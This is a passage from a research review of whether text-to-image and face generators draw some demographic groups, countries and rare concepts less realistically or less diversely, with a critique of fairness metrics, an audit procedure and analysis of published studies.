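Three groups with average scores of 76.6, 89.4 and 90.2 get a fairness figure of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, even though the first group scores about 13 points below the others. Dörsch and colleagues suggest cubing the figure, which lowers it to about 0.85. Cubing makes the figure look more alarming but doesn't change how any two systems rank.

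Their other proposal is more useful to a developer who filters images by quality. For every possible threshold, it calculates the fraction of each group's images that the filter would discard and subtracts the lowest fraction from the highest. It then averages these gaps. In an example where the groups' average scores are 72.3, 83.7 and 90.4, the Gini method gives a fairness figure of 0.93, while 1 minus the average discard gap is 0.3. The discard gap can exaggerate small differences when the scores are close together, and it ignores the groups in the middle. Publishing each group's score avoids having to choose between the two measures.

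### A procedure for an audit

An auditor can guard against these failures with seven steps.

1. **Choose the groups, the measures and the largest acceptable gap in advance.** A tolerance chosen after the results are in can turn almost any gap into a pass.
2. **Generate the same number of images for each group, and use equally large reference sets.** Unequal numbers distort FID, coverage and diversity scores even for a perfect generator.
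3. **Match the reference photographs in variety, resolution and lighting.** Then compare random halves of each group's real photographs to find the score that a perfect generator would get.
4. **Have people check the group labels.** Keep malformed faces in the group that the prompt named, so that a classifier cannot remove the worst images, and report separately how often the generator ignored the prompt.
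5. **Test the encoder before trusting it.** Damage real photographs of every group in the same way, check by eye that the damage looks equal, and reject encoders whose distances rise much more for one group. Repeat the main comparison with a second encoder, and test any question-answering model with several questions.
6. **Recruit judges from every group and include real photographs among the images they rate.** Their preferences among real faces give a baseline for their preferences among generated ones. A margin of error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 independent comparisons, and more if a few people make most of them.
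7. **Publish each group's image quality and diversity with margins of error.** Give the score of the worst-served group in full, because a pooled score or a single fairness figure can hide it.

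## Evidence from images of people

Evidence from faces does not clearly support the theory that a generator draws a group of people worse when it has trained on few photographs of them. When researchers varied the racial mix of the training photographs, realism changed only slightly, and mainly among the very best images. Equal numbers of photographs did not guarantee equal scores. Studies of several newer models have found more consistently that faces from some groups look too much like one another.

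### Training on different racial mixes

The cleanest test is to train the same kind of generator several times and change only the people in the photographs. Maluleke and colleagues did this with their three generators, each trained on 12,000 portraits, of which 80, 50 or 20 per cent showed Black people. They took 1,000 images from each generator and collected 54,000 judgments about which of two images was more likely to be fake, or about 36 judgments per image. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of many paired contests into a ranking. It gives each image $i$ a strength $s_i$ such that

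$$P(i \text{ looks more real than } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

The generator trained mostly on white faces supplies more white faces to the ranking. To correct for this, Maluleke and colleagues divided each generator's count by the proportion of that race in its training set, then converted the results to percentages. If the racial mix of the training set made no further difference, each generator would get about 33 per cent.

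| Highest-ranked faces | From the mostly Black generator | From the balanced generator | From the mostly white generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, top 10 | 0 faces (0%) | 2 (29%) | 8 (71%) |
| White, top 50 | 4 (22%) | 16 (36%) | 30 (42%) |
| White, top 500 | 68 (33%) | 181 (36%) | 251 (31%) |
| Black, top 10 | 7 faces (49%) | 2 (23%) | 1 (28%) |
| Black, top 50 | 31 (45%) | 16 (37%) | 3 (17%) |
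| Black, top 500 | 275 (35%) | 161 (33%) | 64 (32%) |

Ten faces are too few to be strong evidence. For example, the 28 per cent for Black faces from the mostly white generator comes from a single image. The top 25 faces of each race are better evidence. Eighteen of the white faces came from the mostly white generator, and 19 of the Black faces came from the mostly Black one. If the mix had no effect, results at least this lopsided would occur about 5 and 2 per cent of the time, respectively.

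The pattern disappears by the top 500, which is about half of all the faces of each race. A generator trained on 2,400 photographs of a group therefore produced typical faces of that group about as well as one trained on 9,600, but it produced fewer outstanding ones.

The paper's abstract and introduction are inconsistent about Black faces. According to the abstract, the best images of each race come from a generator trained on many images of that race. According to the introduction, the quality of Black faces stayed constant regardless of the racial mix of the training data. The table's results for the top 50 images support the abstract, while those for the top 500 support the introduction.

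A simpler test also found no effect. Workers judged single images as real or fake. Among the images they judged real, the ratios of Black to white faces were 0.26, 1.1 and 3.8, close to the training ratios of 0.25, 1 and 4. If workers had accepted Black faces from the generator trained mostly on white faces only half as often as white ones, the first ratio would have been about 0.13. The generators' nearly identical FIDs are weaker evidence, because each FID pools both races and compares a generator with its own training mix.

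The supplementary counts provide weak evidence that the racial mix of the training data also affects ordinary faces. When workers compared a white and a Black face from the same generator, they judged the white one more real 60 per cent of the time if the generator had trained mostly on white faces or on a balanced mix, and 55 per cent of the time if it had trained mostly on Black faces. With real photographs, they also favoured the white face 55 per cent of the time, so only the generator trained mostly on Black faces matched the result for real photographs. The difference between the generators is about five percentage points, and its margin of error is hard to estimate because the same images and workers recur throughout.

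The race comparison also leaves out many of the worst images. Workers could not tell the person's race in 41 per cent of the lowest-ranked quarter of images, compared with 3 per cent of the highest-ranked quarter. Faces of unclear race made up 14 to 16 per cent of those shown from each generator, so they were about equally common whatever the training mix. But nobody can know which race these faces would have shown if the generator had drawn them properly, so the comparison could miss a failure that mostly affects one group.

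The experiment tested only a moderate imbalance. The rarer group made up a fifth of the photographs, whereas FFHQ has about 17 white faces for every Black one. The images were only 128 pixels wide, too small to show much skin texture or hair.

### Equal numbers, unequal scores

Balanced training sets should produce equally good images of each group if only the number of photographs matters. Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, trained a diffusion model and a StyleGAN2-ADA on portraits from FairFace. They used training sets of five sizes, each split equally between white and Black people. They computed a separate FID for each race, using a classifier that recognised race correctly in 97 per cent of test photographs.

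| Training images | Diffusion, white | Diffusion, Black | GAN, white | GAN, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 62.86 | 70.54 | 112.81 | 121.99 |
| 700 | 68.26 | 80.20 | 79.66 | 79.31 |
| 1,000 | 60.05 | 68.38 | 69.14 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 90.91 | 105.87 | 28.31 | 25.69 |
| 10,000 | 96.63 | 88.72 | 18.04 | 17.02 |

The diffusion model scored better on white faces at the four smaller sizes, with a gap of 15 points at 5,000 images. At 10,000 images, it scored better on Black faces by 8 points.

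Other results in the paper suggest that much of this is noise. Perera and Patel trained another diffusion model on 10,000 photographs from the same pool, with equal numbers of men and women. It scored 48 for men and 49 for women, roughly half the scores of the model trained on racially balanced data. The two models had the same design and amount of training data, so their overall quality should have been similar. If separate training runs can differ by 40 points, a gap of 8 or 15 points between races is weak evidence of a real difference.

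The diffusion models' scores also got worse as the training set grew, although more data should improve them. Perera and Patel suggest that models trained on a few hundred images scored well because they copied those images, and they show several copies. Copying improves FID scores here because FID compares the generated images with the training photographs. At 5,000 and 10,000 training images, the diffusion models also produced far more white faces than Black ones, even though the training data was balanced. A smaller sample raises FID, so this imbalance could account for some of the 15-point gap at 5,000. It cannot account for the reversal, because at 10,000 the group with fewer generated images got the better score.

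This experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes training density as a cause of poor quality. The training data contained equal numbers of photographs of each race, so the gaps must have come from something else, such as chance, copying, or greater variety in the photographs of one race. An experiment would show an effect of density only if the gap had the same direction across several training runs and grew as one group became rarer.

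The GANs behaved more as one would expect, with scores that improved at every increase in data. The gap between races shrank from 9 points at 300 images to 1 point at 10,000, where Black faces scored slightly better. At 10,000 images, the gap between men and women was below 1 point on both FairFace and FFHQ. For GANs at least, balanced data went along with nearly equal quality by race and gender.

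Perera and Patel trained GANs on FFHQ portraits with equal numbers from seven age groups. At all five training set sizes, images of people aged 51 to 60 had the best (lowest) FID, and one of the two groups under 20 had the worst. With 10,000 training images, the scores were 30 for ages 51 to 60 and 44 for ages 11 to 20. Such a consistent gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the number of photographs cannot explain it because the groups were equal in size. One possible cause is that FFHQ's pictures of young people vary more in pose and expression, which would make them harder to learn and would also raise the FID of a good generator. Nobody has separated these two effects.

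Training on neither the balanced set nor the full set corrected the demographic shares in the diffusion models' output. White people made up 57 per cent of the photographs in the full set but 66 per cent of the faces that a diffusion model generated after training on it. Zhang and colleagues found much smaller shifts with a large diffusion model, so this amplification may come from using a weak model rather than from diffusion itself.

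### Faces that look more real than photographs

In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid in which 315 people judged whether faces were real or made by StyleGAN2. Participants judged the generated white faces to be real 69.5 per cent of the time, but the real white faces only 52.2 per cent of the time. For faces that were not white, the figures were 50.5 per cent for generated faces and 51.3 per cent for real ones.

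The groups differed clearly, but not in the way the theory predicts. Generated faces of Black, East Asian and South Asian people were as convincing as photographs. Generated white faces were more convincing than photographs, which Miller and colleagues call hyperrealism. When a new group of 124 white Americans judged the white faces, the result was nearly the same. They took the generated faces to be real 65.9 per cent of the time, against 51.1 per cent for the photographs.

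Miller and colleagues use face-space theory to explain why generated white faces can look more real than photographs. In this psychological model, people store faces according to how far they differ from an average. Most faces lie near the centre, where they seem familiar and are hard to remember individually. StyleGAN2 was trained on mostly white portraits, so it may have learned the average white face especially well and produced faces close to it. That would link the effect to training density, but the experiment tested only one trained generator and cannot rule out other causes. If the explanation is right, the group with the most photographs got realistic faces with too little individuality, and looking more real than a photograph can be a sign of low diversity.

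The design could also have missed a weakness in the generator, because the researchers removed faces with obvious defects before the experiment. If the generator produced such defects more often in Black or Asian faces than in white ones, the ratings would not reflect that difference.

The effect was large enough to skew the selection of faces in a later experiment by other psychologists. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) describes the experiment, which reused the same collection and needed generated faces that people classify correctly 64 to 84 per cent of the time. The researchers tried to divide their 40 faces evenly among the ethnic groups, but ended up with 16 Black faces, 14 East Asian, 9 South Asian and one white.

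Guo, Zhu and Huang, in *Are GANs Biased?* (2022), looked for defects more directly. They first taught online workers the typical flaws of generated faces, such as odd teeth and mismatched sides, and then showed them 200 StyleGAN2 faces and 200 real ones. Their quality score is

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{fraction of generated faces that workers accept as real}}{\text{fraction of real faces that workers accept as real}},$$

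computed separately for lighter and darker skin. A score of 1 means that generated faces pass as often as photographs.

In the basic version of the test, darker-skinned faces scored 0.40 and lighter ones 0.55, a significant difference. When workers also had to name each face's eye colour, to keep them attentive, darker faces scored 0.61 and lighter ones 0.60. With triple the pay, darker faces scored slightly lower both with and without the eye-colour question, but neither difference was significant. In a fifth version, which asked about gender instead of eye colour, darker faces scored 0.50 and lighter ones 0.59, a significant difference. Darker faces scored lower in four of the five versions, but the gap varied with the pay and the added question, which have nothing to do with the generator. Guo and colleagues rightly call their evidence preliminary.

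The two studies are compatible. An average-looking white face can fool someone who forms a general impression, while a person trained to look for bad teeth may notice faults in any group. The workers in Guo and colleagues' study accepted only about 30 to 40 per cent of the generated faces, which suggests that the training worked.

### Text-to-image models from 2022 and 2023

Researchers can name a group in a text prompt and then rate the resulting images. Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists tuned for photographic images. Prompts such as "Indian man" produced faces that looked much alike, so the researchers instead used personal names, each representing an ethnicity and a sex. They used GPT-3.5, a language model, to generate lists of celebrities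 and of ordinary names.

The researchers then edited every portrait with SEGA, a method that steers the denoising steps towards a described change. The edits made the subjects older or younger, or added a smile, sunglasses or facial hair. In three surveys of 85 people each, participants rated the original and edited portraits from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating of the originals, with the change after editing in brackets.

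| Set of portraits | East Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision, ordinary names | 4.46 (−0.20) | 4.40 (−0.12) | 4.39 (−0.19) | 4.52 (−0.18) |
| Realistic Vision, celebrities | 4.25 (−0.19) | 4.24 (−0.09) | 4.05 (−0.11) | 4.10 (−0.59) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, celebrities | 4.12 (−0.10) | 4.15 (−0.16) | 4.11 (−0.12) | 4.04 (−0.12) |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that people rated images of majority groups higher, but the table supports this only for ordinary names. Among Realistic Vision's celebrities, people rated East Asian and Black faces highest. Among Stable Diffusion 2.1's celebrities, they rated white faces lowest, but ratings in that set showed no statistically clear dependence on group. Ratings in the two Realistic Vision sets showed a statistically clear dependence, although the largest gap in either was about a fifth of a point. Differences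 this small are unlikely to matter much to someone who wants a usable portrait.

Editing caused the largest gap in the study. Pictures of white celebrities lost 0.59 points, three times the next largest loss in that set, and ended at about 3.5, while every other group stayed above 3.9. SEGA also made the requested change properly in only 51 per cent of these pictures, compared with 70 to 81 per cent for the other groups. White celebrities are presumably among the people best covered by the training data, so a shortage of training images is unlikely to explain the gap. A famous face may be harder to edit when the model has learned it from many similar photographs, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not test this.

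The selection of images probably narrowed the gaps. The researchers adjusted the prompts until the faces looked good, and for Realistic Vision they also specified things to exclude, such as cartoons and poor image quality. They stopped using ordinary names with Stable Diffusion 2.1 because the faces stayed poor even after rewording. The model had to generate those faces without training images of the person, so they were the most likely to reveal a weakness in sparse latent regions.

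Occupations also let researchers test the effect of rarity, since there are more photographs of male roofers than of female ones. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) collected image-search results for phrases such as "female doctor" and used FID to compare them with images from DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. With some exceptions, images of the gender that a model usually generated for an occupation scored better. Images of men scored better for chief executives, crane operators, roofers and bus drivers, and images of women scored better for nurses, childcare workers, primary school teachers and administrative assistants.

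Of the results on people, this one fits the theory best, because the gender with the better score depends on the occupation. A general tendency to draw men better, or an image encoder that handles men's faces better, could not produce that pattern. But FID does not show what was wrong with the pictures. DALL-E 2 scored 201 for "an announcer", which gave mostly men, and a worse 237 for "a female announcer". The women looked alike and most appeared East Asian, but they were not obviously malformed. Naik and Nushi suspect that low diversity caused much of the difference in DALL-E 2's scores, so a worse score may often reflect a narrower range of people rather than lower image quality.

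Two other problems affect the comparison. Search results for "female roofer" may mix staged stock photographs, drawings and pictures of other things, which would raise the FID of even a perfect generator. The models also sometimes drew the wrong gender, which raises a prompt's FID however good the pictures are otherwise. Stable Diffusion drew women in 60 per cent of its pictures of "a male administrative assistant" and 53 per cent of those of "a male receptionist", and it drew men in 24 per cent of its pictures of "a female police officer". DALL-E 2 made this mistake less often, typically in about 5 per cent of images, so its scores are better evidence about quality.

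Naming the less common gender in the prompt therefore corrected its share of the images but did not close the gap in FID. Adding "female" to a prompt produces more women, but in these two models the images of women were often less varied or less like real photographs than the images of men.

### Sameness within groups in newer models

By 2025, most popular generators could draw a convincing face, and researchers turned to how much the faces differ from each other. Mucher and colleagues compared races in this way in their 2026 audit of Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Besides shares and skin tones, they measured how similar the faces within each group were. A face recognition network turned each face $i$ into a feature vector $h_i$, and the homogeneity gap of group $g$ is

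$$\underset{i,j\in g}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(h_i,h_j)\;-\;\underset{i\in g,\;k\notin g}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(h_i,h_k).$$

The first term is the average similarity of two faces from the same group, and the second is the average similarity between that group's faces and everyone else's. A larger gap means a group's faces resemble each other more. The researchers also computed this gap with CLIP features, which reflect clothing, style and composition as well as the face.

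Faces classified as Black were more alike than those of other groups in all three models. The pattern was strongest in Flux Schnell, which had a gap of 0.110 for Black faces even though its faces were the most varied overall. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the most similar faces and compositions of the three models, despite its wide range of skin tones. Its gap for white faces was fairly large at 0.107, compared with 0.065 for Asian faces. For Asian people, both Stable Diffusion and Imagen showed larger gaps in CLIP features than in facial features, so these images may be alike more in style than in facial features.

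Imagen's results for dark skin look the most dramatic, but they rest on few images. Mucher and colleagues measured lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Imagen's faces below 40 had an average similarity of 0.405, against 0.183 for those between 40 and 55. Only 40 of its roughly 15,000 images were in the darker group, and only 172 showed people classified as Black. If a few prompts produced most of those 40 images, the faces might resemble each other for that reason alone. Flux Schnell drew dark skin more often and showed a smaller difference, with a similarity of 0.342 for the darkest faces and 0.251 for the lightest.

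A larger problem is the lack of a baseline from real photographs. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that real faces of one race also cluster in a recognition network's features. A network that is worse at telling Black people apart will also score their faces as more similar. Babnik and Štruc's results on face-quality algorithms give some reason to suspect such a bias. Computing the same gap for real ID photographs and subtracting it would show how much of the sameness comes from the generator. Until someone does this, the ranking of the three models is more reliable than the comparison between races, because the same network measured every model.

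The prompts were also designed to limit variety. They specified a standard ID photo with a neutral expression and a clean background, which made race and skin tone easier to classify. The study did not measure realism. Mucher and colleagues treat diversity as one aspect of image quality, so they could give a generator a poor score even if all its faces looked like photographs.

Skin tones show a similar narrowing in a somewhat older model. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion with 93 stigmatized identities, including racial and ethnic ones. Skin tones in images from Stable Diffusion XL, the newest of the three, varied about 30 per cent less than in those from its predecessors, and between 19 and 56 per cent less than in collections of real faces, depending on the collection. The skin tones of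 racial and ethnic groups were more uniform than those of other identities. The comparison with real faces makes this stronger evidence of lost diversity than similarity scores alone are. A newer model can therefore produce better-looking pictures but cover less of the variety within a group.

Models can also fail to draw the skin tone that a user asks for. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested this with 200 images per skin tone from each of three open models. Stable Diffusion XL had trouble with dark skin and often drew light skin too dark. SD3-Large-Turbo mixed up the middle tones, and FLUX.1 dev did worst on the lighter ones. In these errors the image did not match the prompt, but the face may still have been realistic. The pattern is hard to explain by a rule that models always draw the rarest skin tone worst, unless the three training sets differed greatly. The developers have not published enough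 about their training data to check this.

*TrueSkin* also found that other words in the prompt changed the skin tone. Prompts for braided hair produced darker skin, and pale skin appeared with cold surroundings. This resembles the feature borrowing that researchers have seen in rare classes. If most people with braids in the training photographs have dark skin, a prompt for a pale person with braids leads to a sparse region of the latent space, where the model may generate the more common combination instead.

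### Current systems without a test of quality by group

Recent audits of the most widely used commercial systems mostly measure how often each group appears. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recorded the gender and skin tone of the people drawn by default by GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, two leading systems of early 2026. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight open models released between 2023 and 2025, four Western and four Chinese. Young Black women made up 1.3 per cent of the faces, a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce. The study also scored attractiveness, which fell sharply when the prompt asked for a disgusted person, but attractiveness is not image quality. Neither audit compares how realistic the faces of different groups are.

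Experiments on realism have seldom separated demographic groups. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) reports that participants recognised only 20 per cent of faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic and accepted 62 per cent of real photographs as real. They therefore judged ChatGPT's faces real more often than photographs, as had happened with StyleGAN2's white faces. The 20 per cent figure is an average over all the faces, so it could hide a group whose faces people recognise as synthetic half the time.

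*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing racial groups. Its 40 faces included Black, East Asian, South Asian and white people, and half were generated by Adobe Firefly, a commercial diffusion model. The 172 participants classified about 65 per cent of the faces correctly. They judged roughly 74 per cent of the real faces and 43 per cent of the generated ones to be real, so Firefly's faces were not hyperreal. This suggests that hyperrealism depends on the generator and does not automatically increase as the technology advances. The published results do not report accuracy by race, and with 20 generated faces spread over four groups, any such breakdown would have relied on only a few images per group. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and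 Albonico, 2026) used only white faces, so it could not compare groups.

Recent tests that compare groups on newer systems cover narrower tasks. Seo and colleagues measured how open image editors changed skin tone and apparent race in portraits, and Mucher and colleagues measured how alike the images were from fast, cheap versions of the generators they tested. None of these studies shows whether GPT Image 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image or the full version of Imagen 4 draws an older Black woman as realistically as a young white man. The developers may have tested this themselves.

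Some of the missing evidence would take little work to collect. Wei and colleagues replaced every picture in which a face detector found no face with a newly generated one. They counted these failures for each model and emotion, but not for each group of people. Counting them for prompts that name a group would give a rough failure rate for that group. Somebody would have to check the rejected pictures by eye, because a face detector can miss a well-drawn face, and frightened people in these pictures often covered their faces with their hands.

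## Evidence from places, objects and rare concepts

Experiments on objects and places show the effect of a shortage of training images more clearly than experiments on faces do. Generators often draw rare things, such as an obscure bird, as something else. A shortage of training images explains this error well, but it explains much less about the best-known problem with places, the stereotyped pictures of Africa and West Asia.

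### Cars and stoves around the world

In May and June 2023, Hall and colleagues tested how well five text-to-image models draw ordinary objects from different parts of the world. The models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, a paid version of 2.1, an open model called GLIDE, and a paid model of the same design as DALL-E 2. The reference photographs came from GeoDE, for which residents of Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe photographed objects around them. Hall and colleagues kept 27 objects and used 180 photographs of each from every region, so that all regions had the same mix of objects. Their prompts named the object alone ("car"), the object with a region ("car in Africa") or the object with a country ("car in Nigeria"). A full set of images for one prompt form contained about 29,000 images.

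When the prompt named only the object, precision and coverage (realism and diversity relative to the photographs) were similar for all six world regions. This test compares the same kind of generated car with real cars from each region, so a model's standard car is about as close to the cars photographed in Africa as to those photographed in Europe. There were exceptions for some objects. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 mostly drew freestanding stoves from the front and missed the portable stoves and flat gas cooktops that appear in GeoDE's photographs from West Asia.

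Once the prompt named the world region, images for Africa, West Asia and East Asia scored lower than those for Europe and the Americas. Almost every image for "car in Africa" showed a boxy off-road vehicle in a rural or desert landscape, which was rare in the real photographs. For stoves in West Asia, the DALL-E 2-type model generated round basins filled with coal, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 placed cookers outdoors. In four of the five models, adding the world region lowered precision and coverage overall, so a user who wanted a typical African car would often have done better to leave "Africa" out of the prompt.

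Using country names instead of world regions in prompts raised coverage for most regions in every model except GLIDE. The images of cars in Africa then included sedans and more built-up surroundings. The models could therefore generate these things, but seldom did when prompted with "car in Africa".

Both versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to score below the older 1.5. Hall and colleagues suggest that extra rounds of training on attractive pictures moved the newer versions away from ordinary photographs. They did not test this, and the training data also differed, with 2.1 starting from about five billion images and 1.5 from about two billion. More data therefore did not by itself produce better pictures of the world.

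### The choice of reference photographs

The low scores for Africa depend on which photographs the generated images are compared with. Hall and colleagues repeated the comparison with Dollar Street, a collection whose photographers sought out poor and remote places. With these photographs as the reference, naming the world region in the prompt improved the scores for Africa.

Two differences between the collections probably explain the reversal. Dollar Street contains more low-income homes, which look more like the models' stereotype of Africa. GeoDE required the object to fill at least a quarter of the picture. Dollar Street had no such rule, so its photographs show more of the surroundings. A generator that puts every African car on a dirt road scores worse against a reference set with few dirt roads.

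Neither collection is a representative sample of a continent. The dirt road is a real African scene, but the problem is that the models generated little else. The image encoder, Inception-v3, could add its own bias because it was trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with little geographic variety.

### Objects and backgrounds

A score for a whole picture cannot show whether a problem lies in the object, such as a car, or the background, such as a road. In *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*, Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024) scored the two separately, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 only. They used a segmentation program to outline the object in each real and generated picture. The image encoder, a transformer that processes a picture as a grid of small patches, then used either only the patches containing the object or only the remaining patches.

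Backgrounds were less realistic than objects: their average precision was 0.48, compared with 0.62 for objects. They also varied more between world regions. Background coverage was highest for Southeast Asia, at twice the level for Africa, where it was lowest. For objects, the highest regional coverage was only 1.2 times the lowest.

The generated objects were stereotyped too. More than 90 per cent of the cars generated for Africa were dirty and rusty, and none was a red sedan, although red sedans appear in the real photographs. The images generated for Europe also showed stereotypes, such as cooking pots outdoors on stone or in front of brick walls.

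Sureddy and colleagues then changed the prompts from the form "bag in Europe" to "European bag".

| Score | "Bag in Europe" | "European bag" |
|---|---|---|
| Object precision, average | 0.617 | 0.665 |
| Object coverage, worst world region | 0.352 | 0.344 |
| Background precision, average | 0.481 | 0.466 |
| Background coverage, average | 0.383 | 0.461 |
| Background coverage, worst world region | 0.278 | 0.423 |

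Background coverage in the worst world region rose by 52 per cent, with little loss elsewhere. The same model, trained on the same data, produced both sets of pictures, so missing photographs cannot explain the part of the gap that the new wording removed. The phrase "in Africa" may have caused the model to show Africa itself, which put a landscape behind every bag. The adjective may also affect the picture less, so that the model draws the plain backgrounds it uses when no place is named.

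### Counting training images per concept

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested the effect of training density more directly. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts, such as objects, animals and activities, appears in five large training sets. An image counted only if its caption contained the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of ten versions of CLIP and 24 text-to-image models.

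Performance followed a log-linear trend. If $n$ is the number of training images of a concept, then

$$\text{score} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n,$$

so each equal gain in score takes ten times as many images. Suppose that $b$ is five points. A concept with 1,000 images then needs 9,000 more to gain five points, another 90,000 for the next five and 900,000 for the five after that.

The same formula implies that moderate differences in the number of examples have small effects. A fourfold difference has an effect of $b \log_{10} 4 \approx 0.6\,b$, or three points in this example. Maluleke and colleagues varied the number of faces of each race by a factor of four and found only slight differences in realism. That result would fit the formula, but nobody has shown that the realism of faces follows it.

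The trend is well supported for CLIP. It persisted when the researchers took a training set of 200 million images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in a model trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. Rarity reduced accuracy less in larger models. Among models trained on the same two billion image-text pairs, one of the smallest was 25 percentage points less accurate on 290 very rare concepts than on ImageNet, while the largest was 17 points less accurate.

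The evidence for image generation is weaker. The models generated four pictures for each prompt, and the main result uses an aesthetic score, which is a network's prediction of how attractive people would find a picture. An attractive picture of the wrong bird can therefore score highly. Common concepts may also be prettier subjects, and the score covers the whole picture, including parts unrelated to the rare concept. A second measure, CLIPScore, compares the picture with the prompt, but CLIP recognises rare concepts poorly, so a correct picture of one may get a low score.

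Human ratings from an earlier benchmark showed inconsistent trends, so Udandarao and colleagues ran a small study. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate portraits of 360 public figures from the prompt "headshot of" followed by a name. Six volunteers compared the portraits with real photographs and judged whether each showed the right person; an answer of "somewhat" counted as half. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of captions that contained the name. This is the paper's best evidence about generation because the volunteers judged whether the model had generated the person named in the prompt. The scores do not measure image quality, since a flawless portrait of the wrong person would have scored zero.

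The researchers also used three models to generate pictures of the 25 rarest and 25 most common concepts on their list. For each picture, a program found the most similar photograph in a gallery of real ones. That photograph showed the right concept less often for the rare concepts than for the common ones, by 13 percentage points for Stable Diffusion XL, 11 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 8 for Dreamlike Photoreal, a model tuned for photographic images. Many rare concepts are species that closely resemble others, which makes them harder to match even when the picture is correct. Running real photographs through the same search would show how much of the gap comes from this resemblance.

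### Three failures that look alike

A score for "stove in West Asia" can be low because the stove is malformed, because it is well drawn but the same stereotype every time, or because the picture contains no stove. People can also find it hard to separate such problems. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports that representatives of disability communities, who rated generated pictures of their own members, could not consistently separate quality of representation from image quality.

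Image models sometimes draw the wrong object, and sparse training data best explains this failure, at least when the object is rare. Stable Diffusion models drew the wrong bird for "chuck-will's-widow", a North American nightjar, and did not seem to recognise "ocarina", a small wind instrument. In the study of public figures, the same failure became more common as names became rarer. Chance also affects the result, since a well-chosen starting noise can sometimes produce a rare concept that most random noise misses.

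Common objects can go missing too. When Hall and colleagues added a world region to the prompt, the pictures matched the object's name less well in all five models. The paid version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 often drew a landscape without the object, and low-scoring pictures of bags often showed the flag of the country in the prompt. Bags are common in training data, but captions that combine them with a place may be rare. In a search of about 14.8 million training pairs, fewer than 50 captions combined "car" or "bag" with "Africa" or "Europe". At that rate, two billion pairs would contain fewer than 7,000 such captions. The search was too small to show whether Africa had fewer than Europe.

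Some parts of the world are scarce in the training data. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find place names in the captions of three large training sets, for 20 subjects such as houses, roads and beaches. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48 per cent of the captions with a location, Africa for 3.8 per cent and South America for 1.8 per cent.

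The number of images of a country only moderately predicts how varied they are. In the English part of Re-LAION, one of the three training sets, the correlation between the two averaged 0.54. Norway had more images than Mexico, but Norway's were less varied and mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges.

A model's pictures can also be much less varied than its training photographs. Basu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.3, from 2022, to generate 250 pictures for each combination of subject and country. Compared with training photographs of the same subject and country, the pictures had moderate to high precision but almost no recall on any continent, even North America, which has about 43 per cent of the located captions in the English part of Re-LAION. Cars generated for India looked old and battered, although the training photographs of Indian cars were varied. The prompts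 may explain part of the difference, since they named only a subject and a country, while even the short captions in the comparison often described a particular scene. Still, a shortage of photographs cannot explain the low diversity for North America. A high guidance scale is a more likely contributor, since it makes pictures of any subject more alike.

*AI's Blind Spots* (2025) similarly found that, in images of towns and cities, open diffusion models associate different place names with different landscapes, such as deserts or dense city centres, yet produce a narrow stereotype for the United States as a whole. A country can therefore be stereotyped even when it has the most training images.

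A small set of photographs whose captions name a place can also be unrepresentative. Two thirds of the Re-LAION captions that mention a car give no location. People usually name a place when it seems worth mentioning, and Hall and colleagues suspect that many captions with place names come from travel sites and stock photographs. Adding more such photographs would increase a country's count without making its pictures more typical.

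There is little evidence that sparse data makes pictures of objects and places look distorted. Low precision does not prove distortion, since a convincing picture of a coal basin can also lie far from GeoDE's photographs. Most of the failures that Hall and colleagues illustrate are stereotypes or missing objects. Rare aircraft are a better example, since the models that Udandarao and colleagues tested often failed to draw them whole. A direct test would have people mark defects only in pictures that show the right object, then compare the number of defects with the number of training images of that object.

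### Newer models

Models from 2025 depict different countries more faithfully than earlier models do, but the gap between richer and poorer countries has hardly narrowed. The best evidence comes from *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025), which had six models draw 576 activities, such as greetings, dances and meals, across 16 countries. Language models listed details that each picture might show, and annotators from the countries involved judged 90 per cent of the details they checked to be correct. The faithfulness score averages how many expected details appear, how few details don't belong, and how little the picture exaggerates national stereotypes.

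| Model | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.60 | 0.55 |
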